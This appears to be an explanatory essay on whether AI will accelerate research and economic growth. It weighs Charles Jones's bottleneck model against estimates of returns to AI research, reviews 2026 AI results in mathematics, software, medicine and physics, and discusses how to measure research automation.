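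Whether AI progress accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the research, and progress accelerates. Below 1, it fades. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

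These estimates are consistent with the evidence Jones cites that progress gets harder as it accumulates. In his notation, if doubling research effort doubles progress, r equals 1/(1 − φ), so r values of 1.2 and 1.9 correspond to φ of about 0.17 and 0.47, both below 1. With full feedback, growth accelerates whenever φ is above 0. In Jones's model, the boost fades at these values, but the model leaves feedback out, which is a serious gap for research on AI itself.

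But the calculation starts from full automation, which leaves no human tasks to act as bottlenecks. Jones's formula has no upper limit in that case either. It is harder to tell whether AI can get that far. Chan and colleagues rely on a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottlenecks, but they concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow things down. Computing power could be another obstacle. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, even if AI designs them.

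One of their supporting arguments is weaker than it looks. They argue that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, and suggest that a much larger workforce could therefore speed it up a great deal. But when bottlenecks are strong, a tenfold cut in one input slows progress by a much larger factor than a tenfold increase speeds it up. If progress is the harmonic mean of two equal inputs, cutting one to a tenth reduces progress to 18 percent of its former rate, while multiplying it by ten raises it to only 182 percent.

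The two sides agree more about the rest of science. Jones said in San Francisco that AI may have its biggest effects on work done entirely on a computer, such as developing algorithms. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. So AI research could accelerate sharply while drug development speeds up only moderately.

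### From faster research to faster growth

Even much faster research may not make the whole economy grow much faster. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones said that over fifty years the number of calculations a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity, the usual measure of economy-wide technical progress, roughly tripled.

Both figures look high. Growth by a factor of 10^17 in fifty years means doubling every ten or eleven months. The usual version of Moore's law, doubling every two years, gives a factor of about 30 million. Tripling in fifty years means growth of 2.2 percent a year, above the 1.8 percent in Jones's paper. His argument still holds with either correction, because 30 million is far more than three.

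Economists call the explanation Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall so far that people spend a smaller share of their income on its products, even though they buy more of them. Spending shifts to industries that have not improved. A combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, so farming is now a small part of the economy. A restaurant works much as it did fifty years ago, and Americans spend more on eating out than on computers. Overall growth then depends more and more on the industries that improve slowly.

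Income also goes to whoever does the work that machines cannot. Huiyu Li, the economist who hosted the talk, remarked that being a bottleneck is a kind of job security. "Bottlenecks save labor," Jones replied, though he added that they can slow growth. He also sees reason for optimism because AI may be well suited to services such as medical diagnosis and legal work, which make up much of a modern economy and have been hard to improve.

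Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy. Suppose productivity grows at 2 percent a year in two equally important industries, and AI raises this to 20 percent in one of them. If the economy's productivity is the harmonic mean of the two, it grows by 10 percent in the first year. Ten years later growth is below 5 percent, and after thirty years it is close to 2 percent again. Health is similar, because someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia.

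Jones and Xiaojie Liu built a growth model on this pattern in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In the model, machines can take over more tasks or get better at the tasks they already do. Taking over tasks raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, while getting better lowers that share because the machines' output becomes cheaper. When the two effects balance, the economy grows at a steady rate even if all technical progress takes place in machines. The model also offers an explanation for computers' limited effect on growth.

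Aghion, Jones and Charles I. Jones had already worked out when AI could make growth explode, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). New ideas raise output, people invest part of the output in more machines, and the machines help produce more ideas. Suppose machines do all the research and new ideas make workers more productive in the usual way. If φ is above zero, growth accelerates so sharply that output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. If φ is below zero, ideas become harder to find too quickly for this to happen.

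If people still do part of the research, θ also matters. At θ = 0, an explosion requires the automation share and φ to add up to more than 1. With φ at 0.3, machines would have to do more than 70 percent of research tasks. If θ is below zero, no fixed share short of 100 percent is enough, because the supply of human work eventually limits what any number of machines can achieve. Growth could still continue at a steady rate if machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, because people could concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

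### Growth of 2.6 percent a year

In his 2025 paper, Jones also imagines a more modest future, in which AI raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year. Over 150 years, living standards would then rise about 50-fold, compared with about 15-fold at the old rate. He describes this as three Industrial Revolutions, meaning that people would end up about three times as rich as they would have been without AI.

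A growth rate of 2.6 percent is 1.44 times a rate of 1.8 percent. Jones's model gives the same factor for an AI that is infinitely productive at half of today's machine tasks and takes over no human ones. But such a boost fades, so keeping growth at 2.6 percent for 150 years would require AI to keep improving or research budgets to grow faster than they otherwise would. Jones uses the scenario to illustrate how much a modest change can add up to, and gives no starting date or probability for it.

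## How much research AI can do so far: mathematics, software and medicine

Bottlenecks stop mattering if AI can take over the tasks that cause them, so Jones's conclusion also depends on how much of research AI can do, which he expects to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, Jones writes that a superintelligent AI could seemingly multiply progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, even such an AI might speed up progress only modestly. He wrote this in September 2025, and results from 2026 allow a first comparison with his expectations.

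### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the most precise estimate possible of how many prime numbers there are below a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

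Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge says he set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and found the right place to try them. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, disputes the popular belief that AI produced the proof alone. He thinks current AI could not have done so, because it needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.

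Both accounts are consistent with AI doing a very large share of the work, but not all of it, with a person still choosing the direction. It is hard to say how long that will last. In August, Anthropic reported only a partial result from Claude, and in July forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a proof before the 2040s.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had proved the local smoothing conjecture a month before Alpöge's announcement. This 1991 conjecture holds that waves stay at their sharpest focus only briefly. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. OpenAI's proof of local smoothing covers every dimension. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (Zhang, 2026), OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18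 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day.

AI has also sped up the checking of older mathematics. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents took eleven days to write a proof of it in Lean. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements. Anthropic says people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem.

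These results strongly support the optimistic half of Jones's prediction. They don't show how much faster mathematics is advancing, because a handful of famous theorems is a poor measure of a whole field and companies choose which problems to work on.

How much AI can do also depends on the outcome measured. AI can now do most of the work of establishing which statements are true, but people still have to read the proofs for mathematicians to understand them. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's own AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and OpenAI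 has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. Understanding is becoming the new bottleneck in mathematics, though AI may ease it by finding shorter proofs. Alpöge expects his own proof to become much simpler, probably soon.

Mathematics has a second advantage, which Jones's contrast between thinking and experiment leaves out. A proof checker catches every false step with almost no effort, so an AI can make thousands of harmless mistakes on the way to a proof. Jones comes close to this point in a footnote, where he says AI's ability to check its own work may be critical to how many tasks it can take over. Fields that consist of thinking but have no such checker, like economics or history, may therefore speed up much less than mathematics.

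### Software and AI research

Software should be another easy case, since programmers do nearly everything on a computer. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI's share of the code the company approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. But research involves more than writing code. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This second measure is closer to what Jones means by automation, because an AI that writes code under close direction still takes up a researcher's time.

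As an illustration, one can put the 26 percent into Jones's formula with his usual starting values, where θ is −1 and machines do half the tasks for a third of the budget. Research then goes 1.2 times as fast if machines get no better on average, and at most 4.1 times as fast if they become infinitely good. With March's 1 percent, the figures are 1.01 and 2.3. By this calculation, the maximum speed rose by about 80 percent in five months.

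This is only an illustration, since a share of work is not a share of tasks in Jones's sense. AI has probably taken over the easier work first, and some of its work may be extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI companies also spend heavily on computing power for experiments, which is research equipment for them, as a particle accelerator is for physicists. A smarter model can use the chips better, but it can't make them infinitely productive. If AI can improve only half of today's machine tasks, as in Jones's more cautious case, the upper limit at 26 percent falls from 4.1 to 2.3.

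Other companies also use AI widely. Google says little about speed in its published account, but reports that AI helps, to varying degrees, with almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas. Wide use need not make progress much faster. If AI took over a tenth of human work and machines got no better, progress would speed up by only 7 percent under Jones's formula. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the productivity gains from automating AI research are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, although those from newer systems are probably getting close.

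So far, the evidence for a large speed-up is weaker in AI research than in mathematics. One reason is that AI research relies less on thinking alone than software design, Jones's example, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. AI also still fails at some of the thinking. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 could not complete some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

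However, people may not keep the more creative tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite evidence that AI can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

### Medicine and physics

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. Its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but predicting protein shapes is only one of the many tasks in drug design.

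A cancer researcher who knows a protein's shape still has to find out what the protein does. Cells change the activity of many proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, and working out how this happens in a tumor requires laboratory methods such as mass spectrometry and specialized microscopy. The researcher then has to find a compound and test it. Jones said in his April 2026 San Francisco Fed talk that AlphaFold would help but was "not going to be a 10X improvement" in the rate of discovering cancer drugs.

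Slow experiments may also hold back the AI itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. A computer can quickly check a proof or a program, but in biology the feedback may have to come from real-world experiments, which are slower and more expensive and give less clear-cut results.

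If a drug takes four years to find and eight years to test, finding it instantly with AI would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. This calculation leaves out the success rate. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI chose candidates that were twice as likely to succeed, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs, although no single trial would be shorter. Jones's model can count this as higher productivity at the task of choosing compounds, but it treats each task's output as separate, so it leaves out how a better choice of compound makes all the later spending more worthwhile. Only trial results from many AI-designed drugs could show whether AI is raising the success rate.

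An AI's mistakes matter less in the early stages of drug discovery than in the later ones. Suppose an AI designs proteins to bind to a target in the body, and each design has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. A laboratory that tests 20 designs has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. It needs only one success, and the failures cost little. But a protein that binds its target is still a long way from being a medicine, and at later stages a single serious side effect can rule out an otherwise excellent drug.

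Some work in physics needs no experiments. The October announcement from OpenAI included a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. This is a great achievement in mathematical physics, but it adds no measurements, and particle physicists still need data to find out what dark matter consists of. Jones's prediction therefore holds better for kinds of task than for whole fields, because AI can transform a subject's theoretical work while its experiments continue at nearly their old pace.

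### How to measure a field

Jones proposes replacing rough comparisons like these with measurements. His method is to choose an outcome, such as a new treatment or a working program, list the tasks that lead to it, and compare how much of each task AI gets done per dollar with how much people do.

Suppose an AI solves 50 problems of some type correctly for $10, while a mathematician solves 4 an hour for $80. The AI gets 5 solutions per dollar and the mathematician 0.05, so the AI is 100 times as cost-effective. The automation share is the proportion of tasks on which machines are more cost-effective than people. A simple average is a misleading way to combine the advantages on individual tasks into one figure. If AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people at one task and equally cost-effective at another, its average advantage is 50.5. The kind of average that Jones's model uses at θ = −1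 gives 3.3.

Errors cause a similar problem, because an exam score is an average, while a research project, like Jones's rocket, can fail because of a single mistake. If a project has 50 steps, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, and any uncorrected error makes the project fail, it succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Raising the chance per step to 99.9 percent would add less than two points to the exam score but raise the project's chance of success to 95 percent. A small improvement on a test that AI has nearly mastered can therefore matter more in practice than a large improvement on a harder test.

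Teams can also add checks, and Jones expects them to when errors would have serious consequences. But checking is itself a task, and it can become the bottleneck if people have to do it. The calculation also holds only if errors are independent, and an AI that misunderstands a project at the start may get many steps wrong at once.

Jones's example of a useful benchmark is PaperBench, which Giulio Starace and colleagues published in 2025. It tests whether an AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and its developers divided the job into 8,316 separately graded tasks. They also recorded how well people did and how long the people and the AI took, which is the information needed to compare output per dollar. The best AI at the time could replicate 21 percent of the work. That figure predates today's models and is now mainly of historical interest, but breaking real research into thousands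 of small tasks is still a good method.

However, replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and give little evidence of how well AI comes up with research ideas or decides which to pursue. It is also unclear to what extent better scores lead to faster work in a real company.

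Estimating θ requires an experiment. Jones suggests changing how much of each task gets done and measuring the effect on overall output. The changes would have to be large. If a team got twice as much done on half of its equally important tasks, its overall output would rise by a factor of 1.33 if θ = −1 and 1.41 if θ = 0, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy trial. If it got ten times as much done on those tasks, the factors would be 1.8 and 3.2. AI may be the first research tool that lets experimenters make such large changes to many different tasks.

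For AI research itself, Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to record how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and what share of R&D spending goes to capital. They also suggest randomized trials that compare people with AI, although these take much more effort. Some of the data would be commercially sensitive, so they recommend that governments set up systems for confidential reporting. Chan, Winter and colleagues go further and suggest that governments consider requiring standardized reports. They want separate figures for research spending on people, on computing power for experiments, and on computing power for running AI researchers. Splitting the computing budget this way would help with Jones's problem of separating AI from the other machines that research needs.

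The capital share is relatively easy to collect and close to Jones's machine expenditure share, but it can mislead when used alone. When bottlenecks are strong, the share of spending that goes to machines rises as they take over more tasks and falls as they become more productive. Suppose machines go from doing half of all tasks to three quarters and become nine times as productive. In Jones's model, their share of the budget stays at exactly one third, even though research becomes four times as fast. Records of researchers' time would show the change, because people would have stopped doing half of their former tasks.
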